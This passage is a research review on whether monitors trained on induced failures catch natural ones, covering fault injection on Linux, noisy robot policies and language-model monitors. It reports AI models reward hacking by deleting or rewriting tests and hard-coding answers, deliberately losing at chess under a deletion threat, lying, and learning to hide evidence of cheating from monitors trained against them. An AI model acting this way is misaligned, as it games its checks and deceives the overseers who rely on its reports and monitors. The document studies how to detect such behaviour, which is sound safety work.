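Irrera and Vieira (2015) pointed out in *Towards assessing representativeness of fault injection-generated Failure Data for Online Failure Prediction* that nobody had studied whether measurements from injected failures were realistic, and began to define ways to quantify how realistic they are. The obvious way is to compare them with measurements from natural failures, but those are scarce.

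Irrera's thesis therefore compares two sets of failures, each produced by injecting bugs into a different Windows library. Irrera trained predictors on the first set and tested them on both. If their AUROC was about as high on the second set as on the first, they had probably learned something more general than the effects of bugs in one library.

Sixteen comparisons covered four versions of the predictor, two workloads, and both crashes and hangs. AUROC fell in 11 and rose in five. The only large rise, from 0.71 to 0.92, is probably a copying error, because the five figures used to calculate it are identical to five reported for a different test. In the other 15 comparisons, AUROC fell by 0.03 on average, and the largest fall was from 0.97 to 0.82. In one setting, the first set contained only six crashes.

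Irrera concludes that injection can generate accurate failure data, though the workload affects the accuracy. However, the experiment shows only that one set of injected failures resembled another. Both sets used the same types of bug in the same numbers, so the change between them was mild, roughly like training a robot's failure monitor on pushes from behind and testing it on pushes from the side.

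### Current practice on Linux

Campos (2021), in *Advanced Online Failure Prediction Through Machine Learning*, applied the approach to a modern version of Linux, using several workloads and a wide range of learning methods. Campos describes fault injection as an accepted source of realistic failure data and reports that predictors trained on this data were accurate.

In *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, Dória and Campos (2026) tested whether a failure predictor still works when the computer's workload changes. They trained it on a workload that mainly used the processor, with 371 measurements every second and 42 failures, then tested it on one that was heavy on disk use and another that was heavy on memory use. For each new workload, they reset only the normal range of each measurement and the alarm threshold, using healthy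 runs of that workload.

| Workload | Failures detected | Median warning | Type of failure correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor (training) | 40 of 42 | 82.5 seconds | 40 of 40 |
| Disk | 41 of 45 | 43 seconds | 14 of 41 |
| Memory | 47 of 50 | 83 seconds | 22 of 47 |

Detection transferred well, although naming the type of failure did not.

The reported false-alarm rate was below 1%, but it covers only runs with no injected bug. It leaves out runs in which a bug caused no failure, and the training workload had 146 of these. A monitor that reacted to the disturbance from any active bug, harmful or not, could have scored just as well. A robot's monitor that detects jitter has the same problem. Irrera's test of single measurements is more reassuring because its 389 runs without a failure appear to have contained a bug, though many of those bugs may never have been executed.

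Dória and Campos also left each of five failure types out of the training data in turn and tested whether a classifier could identify the missing type. It identified none of the 42 failures correctly, which was certain in advance because a classifier can't output a label that was absent from its training data. They did not report how many of these failures the detector would have detected, which would have been better evidence about natural failures of a type that nobody thought to inject.

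None of these researchers report testing a predictor on natural failures. In 2015, Irrera listed a comparison with real failure data first among future work, and eleven years later Dória and Campos still left real failures to future work. As Dória and Campos note, other researchers have used natural failures to train predictors for hard drives and for computing jobs in Google's data centres. But the data on computing jobs don't describe a whole operating system and often have only one reading every five minutes. The high detection rates on Linux therefore show that the predictors transfer between workloads, but without a test set of natural crashes, it remains unknown whether they would catch them.

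### From bugs to noisy policies

A developer of learned policies could apply Natella and Cotroneo's criterion by running an early checkpoint through the tests that the deployed policy had to pass before training a monitor on the checkpoint's failures. A checkpoint that falls over on a flat floor would never have been deployed in the warehouse, so its falls are poor examples of the deployed policy's failures. Stricter tests, however, will leave fewer failures to train on.

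The evidence from software applies only loosely to perturbed policies, because an injected bug and a noisy policy disturb a system differently. The bug changes the code in one place, and until the computer executes that code, the system behaves exactly as the unaltered one would and the monitor receives ordinary measurements. Noise on the warehouse robot's joints alters all 3,000 steps of a one-minute run, so the monitor has many more opportunities to learn the signs of the perturbation.

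Injected bugs are also a more natural cause of failure than random noise added to a robot's joints, since software often fails because of bugs in normal use, while the deployed robot runs without the added noise. If crashes from injected bugs still differ from real crashes, there is less reason to expect a noisy policy's falls to match the deployed policy's. The Linux comparison is too preliminary to settle the matter, since an unrealistic workload could explain its result.

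Some software testing tools resemble action noise more closely, in that they leave a component's code alone and corrupt the values it passes to the rest of the program. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) tested whether this imitates a bug inside the component. They put bugs into three widely used software libraries and recorded what reached the main program. The bugs corrupted more data than the single bits or bytes that such tools usually change. When a library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted data in memory as well. The team concluded that the usual ways of corrupting values are unsuitable for imitating bugs, although the bugs they studied were themselves injected.

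Independent noise on each joint may be unrealistic in a similar way. A policy that misjudges the floor will probably make related errors at the hips, knees and ankles for many steps. A developer could imitate this better by replacing the policy's commands with a coordinated mistake for a short stretch of the run, much as Xu and colleagues did when they edited a robot arm's recordings.

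## Do language-model monitors trained on induced misbehaviour catch natural misbehaviour?

A developer can get a coordinated, plausible mistake from a language model by asking for one. The developer can prompt the model to lie, have a second model write a transcript in which a model cheats, or train the model further so that it cheats habitually. The second model's transcript is off-policy data, because the monitored model didn't write it.

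Much of the recent work concerns *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task the reward was for. For example, a coding model whose program has to pass a test might delete the test.

Some monitors read what the model writes, and are often language models themselves. Others are probes, which, as mentioned earlier, read the model's activations. These are the numbers that its network computes for each *token* (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe calculates

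score = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one token, training sets w and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

A language model computes activations for any text it reads, including text it would never write. A developer can therefore give an honest model a transcript of cheating, record the activations, and train a probe on them before the model has ever cheated. This kind of training would be hard to arrange for a walking robot.

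### A monitor built before the model learned to cheat

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested this idea on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to solve programming problems, and a test program with three loopholes checked its answers. The model could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to everything, ending the process with a success code before the tests ran, or rewriting the test report. The instructions described all three loopholes and told the model not to use them.

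The original model almost always obeyed, hacking in five of 1,995 responses. The UK AI Security Institute had trained a later version in the same environment, where successful hacks earned reward, and that version hacked in about half of its responses.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their monitor without using the later version's responses or activations:

1. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote 1,035 transcripts of reasoning and answers. In 534 the writer uses a hack, in 247 it considers one and rejects it, and in 254 it solves the problem without mentioning hacks.
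2. The original model read these transcripts, and the researchers recorded its activations at one layer.
3. A small network learned to condense all the activations up to token t into a summary z_t of 128 numbers.
4. The researchers froze this network and applied it to the later version's activations as that version wrote its own responses.

Training in the third step minimised a sum of two errors:

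loss = error in predicting z_{t+1} from z_t + 0.1 × error in labelling token t as part of a hack or not.

The first term makes the summary follow how the model's reasoning develops. The second term makes the summary's first number, passed through σ, serve as the monitor's score.

The test set held 553 responses from the later version, 278 of them hacked. The monitor's AUROC was 0.995 for individual tokens and 0.997 for whole responses. When it flagged every response with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, it caught all 278 hacks and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 275 responses. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about hacks. In one, the model decided on a hack but stopped before writing an answer.

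The later version hacked on its own, against its instructions, so these were 278 natural failures of the policy under test.

### The change of text and the change of model

The monitor was trained on text written by another model and the original model's activations, then tested on the later version's own text and activations. To separate the effects of these two changes, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained four monitors, one for each combination of text (written by another model or by the later version) and activations (from the original or later version). All four caught every hacked response in the test, with similar numbers of false alarms.

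Neither change did visible harm, but every monitor had perfect recall on this test, so a small loss wouldn't show. The change of model was also mild, since the later version differed by 360 training steps that adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The comparison covers one such update and one random seed, and the synthetic and natural training sets differed in size.

### What made the test easier

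Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew in advance which three hacks to expect. The instructions named them, the synthetic transcripts contained them, and the labels for whole responses came from a text search for them in the final answer. Measured against those labels, the search itself would have caught every hack with no false alarms. The monitor can do things the search can't, such as point to the passage where the model decides to cheat. But the test can't measure recall on a fourth kind of hack, because the search would have labelled it honest.

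In a related experiment, the researchers used the monitor to steer the later version. Whenever the monitor's score rose above 0.5, they nudged the model's activations to lower it. Hacks fell from 24 of 64 responses to none, and the number of honest solutions that passed the tests rose from 12 to 14. But some answers still cheated by hard-coding outputs. One program, written under stronger steering, counted how many times the tests had called it and returned prepared answers in the right order.

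The later version's responses and Claude Sonnet 5's transcripts probably also shared many phrases, because both models worked from the same instructions. The later version often named a hack just as those instructions did, as in "Instead use hack: Always equal hack: define class that always equals." The researchers who designed Claude Sonnet 5's prompt had also already read some of the later version's responses, and may have unintentionally shaped the transcripts to match.

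The 0.995 figure excludes the hardest tokens, those in passages where the model considers a hack without committing to it. The figure for whole responses includes them. Several of the 14 false alarms came from passages where the model proposed a hack and then rejected it, even though a quarter of the training transcripts showed this behaviour.

Fourteen false alarms in 275 is a rate of 5%, which is tolerable for a model that hacks half the time. If the original model's honest responses set off the alarm at the same rate, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms over 1,995 responses, five of which are hacks.

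### From prompted shortcuts to unprompted ones

A more common approach is to prompt a model to misbehave and train the monitor on the result. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and then removed the prompt. The model had three attempts at each programming problem. In one setting it could edit the test file. In the other it could only read the file, but could still cheat by recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs. *HACKTRACE* prompted the model to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and, in the read-only setting, added that printing the expected outputs would count as success.

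The training set had 133,009 runs, about a fifth of which contained a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues compared several monitors. One of theirs scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so that hundreds of honest tokens don't dilute the signal from a brief shortcut. A rival method, the *self-report probe*, appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to the run, then reads the activations at the end of that answer.

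They then removed the permissive wording and ran the model on problems that had not appeared in training. They kept the same monitors and thresholds, each of which had been set to flag 1% of honest runs under the original prompts. The ranges cover six monitors.

| | Read-only tests | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a shortcut, permissive prompt | 22% | 16% |
| Runs with a shortcut, wording removed | 0.9% (37 of 4,000) | 19.5% (593 of 3,040) |
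| Shortcuts caught, wording removed | 70–86% | 76–96% |
| Honest runs flagged, wording removed | 0.1–0.4% | 1.5–3.0% |
| AUROC, wording removed | 0.97–0.998 | 0.97–0.995 |

The read-only column tests this question directly. The prompt made shortcuts more than 20 times as common, and monitors trained on prompted shortcuts caught most of the 37 that occurred without the prompt. The monitor with the highest recall caught 32 and flagged about 12 honest runs, so nearly three quarters of its alarms were correct. That share is far higher than for the walking-robot monitors, partly because about one run in 100 contained a shortcut, rather than one in many thousands.

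However, recall fell from 91 to 93% for the two self-report probes on the main test set, which combined both settings under the permissive prompts, to 70% and 78% on the 37 unprompted shortcuts. Part of this loss comes from the threshold, which flagged far fewer than 1% of honest runs once the permissive wording was removed. Resetting the threshold on ordinary runs, as described earlier, would recover some of the missed shortcuts.

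The mix of shortcuts also changed. With the permissive prompt, 57% of the read-only shortcuts printed stored outputs, and the rest added special cases for the example inputs to otherwise general code. Without that prompt, only 9 of the 37 (24%) printed stored outputs. Programs with special cases contain more legitimate code, which may make the shortcuts harder to recognise. All 37 came from ten problems, so the recall figures are even less certain than they would be with 37 independent cases.

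In the editable setting, removing the phrase didn't reduce cheating. The remaining prompt still made passing the tests the model's only goal and let it edit them, which was evidently enough to produce cheating. The second column therefore shows that the monitors still work when the prompt's wording changes, but the failures in training and testing arose in almost the same way.

Jiang and colleagues found weaker transfer when they left a whole family of shortcuts out of training. Their monitors still detected shortcuts in the solution file with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC for tampering with the tests was only 0.76 to 0.82. In a new environment, one monitor scored 0.92 and another 0.63. The second had scored higher in cross-validation on the prompted runs, so a developer who chose by performance on induced failures would have picked the monitor that did worse in the new environment.

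The monitors' performance also depended on which runs were labelled as positives. In the editable setting, only 294 of the 11,003 training runs with a shortcut passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones. Monitors trained to recognise only those successes had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65 for shortcut attempts in general. About 97% of attempts were labelled as negatives in their training data, so most of these monitors learned to rank a typical attempt below honest work. Training monitors to recognise all attempts raised the AUROC to about 0.95 or more.

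### Training on a model's own lies

If the main obstacle to transfer were that someone else wrote the training text, a monitor trained on the model's own misbehaviour should do well. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*.

A statement counts as a lie only if it is false and the model knows it. The researchers therefore asked each question twice, once neutrally to record what the model believed and once under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged whether the one given under pressure was a lie. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model playing a publicist denied a client's criminal conviction. In another, a chess program chose a bad move after a warning that a high rating would lead to its deletion. In a third, examples had taught the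 model to choose whichever answer had a star beside it, and it then justified a wrong starred answer without mentioning the star.

Gemma-3 models were trained to answer whether they had lied, using half the types of lie, and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new types, barely better than a model without this training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mixture of lies closed the gap.

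The lies were on-policy but still induced, because the researchers had applied the pressure. The experiment therefore measures transfer from one kind of induced failure to another, and even that transfer was poor. Training on the model's own words did not make up for the types of lie missing from the training data.

When detectors did transfer, it was to behaviour that superficially resembled what they were trained on. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII art also worked on deliberately bad chess, since both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught this pretence, and training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

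Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, so it invents a reason for a starred choice rather than hiding the real one. Some "lies" may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. A prompt that assigns a role may also change what the model believes while it plays that role, which would make the label wrong. The labels were unreliable, since GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them, but noisy labels can't be the whole explanation because the detectors learned the familiar types well from the same labelling process.

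Prompting a larger model worked much better. Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without being trained on them. A prompted monitor isn't trained on examples of failures, so it avoids the transfer problem as long as the model is capable enough and the transcript contains the evidence.

### Monitors that read the giveaway

Hopkins and colleagues print several examples in which the truthful answer and the lie follow different prompts. The chess program that plays honestly is told only that it is strong, while the one that loses on purpose is told that it may be deleted. A detector could score well by recognising the threat, and would then fail on a type of lie that involves no threat.

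*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, whose sandbagging results appear above, found the same weakness for biased answers. Probes had an AUROC of 0.74 when the text could contain evidence of the bias, but 0.58 on models trained to give biased answers without mentioning it. The paper notes that researchers routinely remove such evidence when they test monitors that read a model's output. If they don't also remove it when they test probes, a probe can appear to detect a hidden state when it is picking up what the text reveals.

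Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result doesn't conflict with this. Their later version described its hacks in its reasoning and then wrote them as code, so a monitor that relied on such evidence would have done well. They did not test the monitor on a model that cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A model can also learn to remove the signs a monitor relies on if its developer trains it against that monitor. Jiang and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B whenever a simple word-frequency monitor flagged its code. Within 240 steps, that monitor's AUROC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The model still cheated, but it mostly left out the comments that had revealed the cheating. An activation monitor not used in the training still flagged 96% of these shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues instead based a strong penalty on activation monitors, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing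 solutions to 1–5%, and those monitors remained accurate.

Monitors that read activations can still fail when a model is trained against them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared two ways of using their monitor in training. One reduced the model's reward when the monitor flagged a response. The other adjusted the model's parameters directly to lower the monitor's score, which lets the model change its activations without changing what it writes. After 720 steps of the direct method, the monitor no longer flagged known hacks that the researchers fed through the model. With the reward method, it still caught nearly all of them.

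### Natural and inserted hacks in HackBench

Researchers don't need examples of failures to train a prompted monitor, but they still need them to test it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a test set called HackBench from transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. The agents worked on 13 tasks, such as training a language model within a fixed budget. Agents told not to hack rarely did, and their hacks were of only a few types, such as inventing results or reporting only the best of several random seeds.

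The researchers found 41 runs with natural hacks and made 128 more hacked runs by editing honest ones. A language model inserted commands that carried out a hack, then changed any later output that the hack would have affected. Two other models checked that each insertion was a hack and that the transcript remained consistent, and people settled disagreements.

A monitor had to read the whole transcript, typically over a million characters long, and flag the hacking commands. Half of the runs had only one hacking command. Claude Opus 5 did best. It found 73% of the hacking commands in the average run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. GLM-5.2, which had written the insertions, found 33%.

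Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for natural and inserted hacks, and readers can infer almost nothing about the detection of natural hacks from the combined score. Claude Opus 5 had an average F1 score of 65 out of 100 over the 169 runs. It would have the same average if it scored 0 on every natural hack and 86 on the inserted ones, or 100 and 54.

Natural hacks might be easier or harder to catch than inserted ones. As with edited robot demonstrations, the commands after an inserted hack are left unchanged, so the agent carries on as though it had never cheated. An agent that cheats on its own may refer to the hack later or build on it, which would give a monitor more evidence. But an inserted hack might stand out because it doesn't fit the agent's plan. The sample of natural hacks is also biased, because GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for candidates before people checked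 them. Any natural hack too subtle for that model is missing from the test, which probably makes natural hacks look easier to catch than they are.

All 169 runs contain a hack, so HackBench also can't show how often a monitor would raise an alarm on an honest run.

### Why some monitors transferred and others did not

| Study | Training failures | Test failures | Were the types in training? | AUROC |
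|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Written by another model | Unprompted, after further training | Yes | 0.995 |
| Jiang and colleagues, read-only tests | Prompted | Unprompted | Yes | 0.97–0.998 |
| Jiang and colleagues, test tampering left out | Prompted | Prompted | No | 0.76–0.82 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Prompted | Prompted | No | 0.70–0.75 |

The natural failures in this table were easier to detect than the induced ones. Whether the monitor had trained on the types of failure in the test explains this better than whether the failures were natural. The monitor had trained on every type in the first two rows, but not in the last two. The tasks and models differ between studies, but the middle two rows come from the same model and methods.

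Leaving a type of misbehaviour out of the training data does less harm if the data include something similar. For example, the robot monitors caught weak grips without having trained on them, and the lie detector trained on false claims of inability also worked on deliberately bad chess. Developers who want to catch natural failures may therefore gain more from adding a very different kind of misbehaviour than from collecting more examples of a kind they already have, although Hopkins and colleagues' mixture of lies shows that variety alone does not guarantee transfer.

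The choice of negative examples probably matters too. In both successful studies, these included honest work on the same kind of problem, and under the same instructions, as the cheating. Ustaomeroglu and Qu added transcripts that discuss a hack and reject it, so their monitor could not do well just by detecting talk of hacking. Neither study tested how much these examples contributed, and the false alarms on rejected hacks show that they didn't fully solve the problem.

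The good results on natural failures also depend on what the researchers counted as a failure. Qwen3-8B could cheat only through two files, and GPT-OSS-20B's responses counted as hacked only if they matched one of three known patterns. In an environment with loopholes that nobody has listed, a model could find a new one, and a test with labels like these would count the monitor as correct for not flagging it.

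## How can transfer be tested before deployment?

Few of these experiments would help a developer whose policy almost never fails, because the researchers either tested on more induced failures or studied policies that failed often. Such a developer can still put a monitor through a series of tests, most of which need no natural failures:

1. Leave a whole type of perturbation out of training and test the monitor on it. Poor recall shows that the monitor recognises only the kinds of failure it has seen.
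2. Test the monitor at several noise strengths, down to the weakest that still causes failures. If recall drops along the way, it will probably be lower still on the deployed policy.
3. Compare the monitor's scores on successful runs with and without the perturbation. A large gap suggests that it detects the perturbation rather than the danger.
4. Run the deployed policy normally and count the false alarms, which shows whether the alarm is usable.
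5. Test the monitor on every natural failure available, and train on none of them. Only this step measures natural recall.

### Holding out a type of perturbation

A random split puts near-copies of the training failures into the test set. If the warehouse robot's developer trains the monitor on 900 falls caused by joint noise and tests it on another 100, the result measures only how well the monitor recognises that kind of fall. A harder and more informative test is to train on falls caused by joint noise and sensor noise, then test on falls caused by kicks to the foot, which act more like a trip.

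With six types of perturbation, the developer can train six monitors, each leaving out a different type, set all their thresholds to the same false-alarm rate, and measure each monitor's recall on the type it left out. The lowest of the six recalls matters more than the average, which could hide poor recall on one type, as when CureWM missed the tilted-wrist failures.

A monitor also needs to be tested on tasks it wasn't trained on. Xu and colleagues trained CureWM on edited runs from one set of simulated tasks. Its AUROC was 0.74 on new edited runs from that set, and 0.63, 0.59 and 0.49 on three other sets of tasks.

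### Turning the noise down

The earlier monitor catches 95% of losses of balance and 30% of trips. Suppose that each time the developer reduces the noise by a quarter of its full strength, the rate of losses of balance falls to a seventh of what it was, but the rate of trips falls only by about half.

| Noise strength | Failures per million runs | Share that are trips | Recall | Runs needed for 100 failures |
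|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50,000 | 2% | 94% | 2,000 |
| Three quarters | 7,500 | 7% | 90% | 13,000 |
| Half | 1,270 | 22% | 81% | 79,000 |
| One quarter | 290 | 52% | 61% | 340,000 |
| None | 100 | 80% | 43% | 1,000,000 |

A developer who can do only 100,000 runs has to stop at half noise strength. A straight line through the first three recalls predicts 69% recall at zero noise, but the true figure is 43%. The prediction is too high because trips come to dominate the failures as the noise decreases, and the monitor detects them poorly. Plotting each failure mode's share as well would give the developer some warning, since trips rise from 2% to 22% of failures by half strength. It would not reveal a failure mode that is absent at every strength tested.

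Manufacturers extrapolate in the same way when they run components at high temperature or voltage to make them fail sooner. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, write that engineers typically justify this, "correctly or incorrectly", either with a physical model or with a fitted model backed by enough experience of similar products. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, some of these tests also rely on the assumption that a single known mechanism dominates the failures and that stress accelerates it. A robot developer rarely has a physical model that links joint noise to falls, and in the example two mechanisms respond to noise very differently.

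### Looking for shortcuts

For the third test, the developer calculates the chance that a randomly chosen noisy success scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary success. A value near 0.5 means the noise alone hardly affects the score. A higher value doesn't prove that the monitor relies on a shortcut, because a noisy run that ended well may have come close to a fall. To check for a shortcut, the developer can take states from noisy runs, run the deployed policy from them without noise, and keep only those from which it nearly always recovers. If the monitor still gives these states high scores, it is reacting to something other than danger.

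Another check is to compare only runs with the same perturbation. Xu and colleagues sorted their test runs into 21 groups, each with one type of perturbation at one strength. Within these groups, training raised the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.71. Recognising the perturbation can't explain that improvement, because it is the same for every run in a group.

The developer should also compare the monitor with a baseline that uses only elapsed time. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that on one simulated benchmark, this baseline would flag every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They therefore counted scores only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded run, which reduced the baseline's AUROC to 0.5, the chance level.

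### Counting false alarms and missed failures

In the last two tests, the monitor should record its alarms without acting on them. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether it would have fallen. *ReAP* ran its physical-robot tests this way, which also allowed it to compare several monitors on the same runs.

False alarms are easy to measure. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 successful runs without an alarm show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, as long as the developer didn't also use those runs to set the threshold. In a smaller test, the detector that Santhosh and colleagues trained with generated clips raised no alarms in 41 successful runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. They also corrected labels and excluded recordings after inspecting false positives, which may have made the result look better.

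Measuring recall takes many runs. Suppose the monitor catches 27 of 30 natural failures, or 90%. The 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 73% to 98%. A monitor with recall at the lower bound would catch 27 or more of the 30 failures 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper bound would catch 27 or fewer equally rarely. If the policy fails once in 10,000 runs, collecting 30 failures takes about 300,000 runs. The warehouse robot, which fails a tenth as often, would need three million runs, or almost six years at a minute each.

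Figures for individual failure modes are even less certain. If three of the 30 failures were trips and the monitor caught all three, its recall on trips could still be as low as 37%. A developer who examines the missed failures and adjusts the monitor also needs new failures for the next test, because the old ones have become training data.

### Searching for natural failures

The developer can collect natural failures in fewer runs by choosing the starting conditions. A failure is still natural if the policy is unaltered and the starting condition occurs in ordinary use. At the rates Uesato and colleagues reported for their median humanoid, 30 failures would take about 1,000 runs with their search over starting conditions and 3.3 million without it.

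A simulator can also suggest which conditions to test for failures. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used generated video to predict how much different scene changes would lower a policy's success rate, and ranked the changes in the same order as tests on real robots. The videos also showed a confident mistake, in which a robot told to put an unfamiliar brush in a bowl headed for a banana instead.

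However, a search finds the failures that its predictor expects. Suppose the predictor learned from noisy runs, as the monitor did, and the search finds 27 losses of balance and three trips. The monitor would catch about 88% of these, although its natural recall is 43%. The correction gives each failure the importance weight w of its starting condition:

recall ≈ (sum of w over the failures caught) / (sum of w over all failures found).

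Here, weighting each trip 36 times as much as each loss of balance would bring the estimate back to 43% on average. But the three trips would then have most of the weight, reducing the effective sample size from 30 to about five.

Calculating the weights also requires knowing how likely the search was to select each starting condition. Uesato and colleagues' failure-rate estimator provides these probabilities because it accepts each condition with a probability that it calculates. Their faster search always runs the riskiest of many candidates, so a condition with a low score has almost no chance of being tested. If the monitor under test guides such a search, it will appear to catch nearly every failure.

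### What a statistical guarantee covers

Farid and colleagues derived a guarantee that doesn't require the developer to set aside failures for testing. They ran a fixed policy in N environments drawn independently from one distribution, such as random arrangements of obstacles for a drone. Each run counts as one example, and the monitor's error is the share of runs it misjudges.

Their method, called PAC-Bayes, trains a probability distribution over monitors instead of a single one. It begins with a *prior*, a distribution chosen without the N environments, and adjusts it to fit them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of environments,

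average error in new environments ≤ average error in training + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL divergence measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. If a monitor only memorised its training runs, that distance would have to be large, which would make the bound loose.

For the drone, Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and 10,000 more for the bound. The bound on the monitor's error was 12.8%, and its measured error in simulation was 10.1%. On a real drone, the monitor was wrong in one of 15 flights. But the drone crashed in 25% of simulated runs, so an error of 12.8% could mean the monitor missed about half the crashes. Farid and colleagues therefore also derived separate bounds on the share of failures the monitor misses and the share of successes it flags.

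The bound on missed failures divides the square-root term by roughly the failure rate. For a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, reducing the resulting term to 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 700 million runs, even if KL were zero. A separate test would take about 30,000 runs to produce 30 failures, and if the monitor caught all of them, the test would show that it misses at most 10%. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining meaningful guarantees at 99.9% success remains a problem, and the policies they tested succeeded at most about 88% of the time.

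The guarantee applies only to the policy and the distribution of environments that produced the data. A new warehouse changes how often each situation occurs, and a new policy changes both what the monitor observes and which runs fail. So a bound calculated from the noisy policy's runs doesn't apply to the deployed policy. Conformal calibration also depends on new runs resembling those used for calibration.

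### After a policy update

A result such as 27 out of 30 applies to the version of the policy that produced those failures and may not hold after an update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests and personal information, among other things, then tested the same probes on updated versions of the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54%.

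New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still contained the information in a different form. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by learning how the activations had shifted on the same texts. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70.

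Measuring only AUROC can miss large changes in the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the language model. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by half or more in one other, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. In the nine tests of the study's first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

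Transfer is harder for a failure monitor than for these probes, because an update to the policy also changes which runs fail. Jadhav and colleagues studied 434 recorded runs of robot arms under four types of policy. A monitor's AUROC was 0.62 on the task it had trained on, but 0.54 after a switch to a different task or policy version. Choosing a new threshold can't reverse this drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Most switches changed the task and the policy together, so the drop isn't due to the policy alone.

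Jadhav and colleagues retrained the monitor's last layer after every run, using the run's outcome as the label, which raised AUROC to 0.66. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs would produce almost no failures for this retraining.

Monitors that don't read the policy's activations may transfer more easily. The monitor in *ReAP* uses camera images and the robot's proposed actions. Its main score is the average of recall, with more credit for earlier alarms, and the share of successful runs without an alarm. When *ReAP* trained the monitor on one policy and tested it on another, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.75 in one direction and from 0.70 to 0.63 in the other.

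After any update, the developer should count false alarms again and reset the threshold. After fine-tuning, the developer should repeat the whole series of tests. Running the updated policy from the starting conditions of old natural failures takes little extra work, but it can't reveal failures that the update introduced.

### When natural failures are too few

A developer with only a few natural failures may want to train on some of them. Santhosh and colleagues found that their detector did better when trained on 29 real failures and 75 generated clips than on the real failures alone. They repeated the comparison on three other tasks with two sizes of model, and adding generated clips raised recall in five of the six cases. For a drawer task, recall rose from 83% to 97% with the smaller model, but for placing tubes in a rack it stayed at 53%. They didn't train on generated clips alone,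 so their results don't show how much the real failures contributed.

A failure used to train a monitor can't also be used to test the same monitor. If the developer moves ten of the 30 failures into training and the monitor catches 18 of the other 20, the interval for recall widens to between 68% and 99%. *Cross-validation* partly avoids this problem. The developer divides the failures into three groups and trains three monitors, testing each on the group left out of its training. The combined result covers all 30 failures, but it describes three slightly different monitors rather than the one that will be deployed.

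Resetting the threshold on successful runs is worth doing in any case, but it doesn't improve a poor ranking. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that adding perturbed runs to the training data raised the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.18 across four settings, while using them only to set the threshold raised it by 0.004 to 0.04.

The remaining option is to combine a monitor trained on induced failures with one trained on successes, because neither type is consistently better. In Jadhav and colleagues' simulations, a monitor that measured how unfamiliar each situation was had an AUROC of 0.81 on one set of tasks and 0.66 on another, while a frozen monitor trained on failures had 0.70 and 0.71. In one *ReAP* comparison, FIPER, which trains on successes, had a higher balanced accuracy than the failure-trained monitor (0.81 against 0.77), but its alarms came much later.

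Suppose the familiar monitor catches 30% of trips and 95% of losses of balance, and a second monitor trained on successes catches 50% of each type. If their misses are independent and either can raise the alarm, together they catch 65% of trips and 97.5% of losses of balance. On the natural mix of failures, recall rises from 43% to about 72%.

The two monitors' false alarms also add up. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the developer can set each threshold to flag 0.5% of successful runs, which will reduce each monitor's recall somewhat. *ReAP* got a better main score when either of its two models could raise the alarm than when both had to agree, but the either-model rule gave FIPER far too many false alarms. Neither test combined a monitor trained on induced failures with one trained on successes, so the developer would have to measure the benefit of combining them at a fixed false-alarm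 rate.

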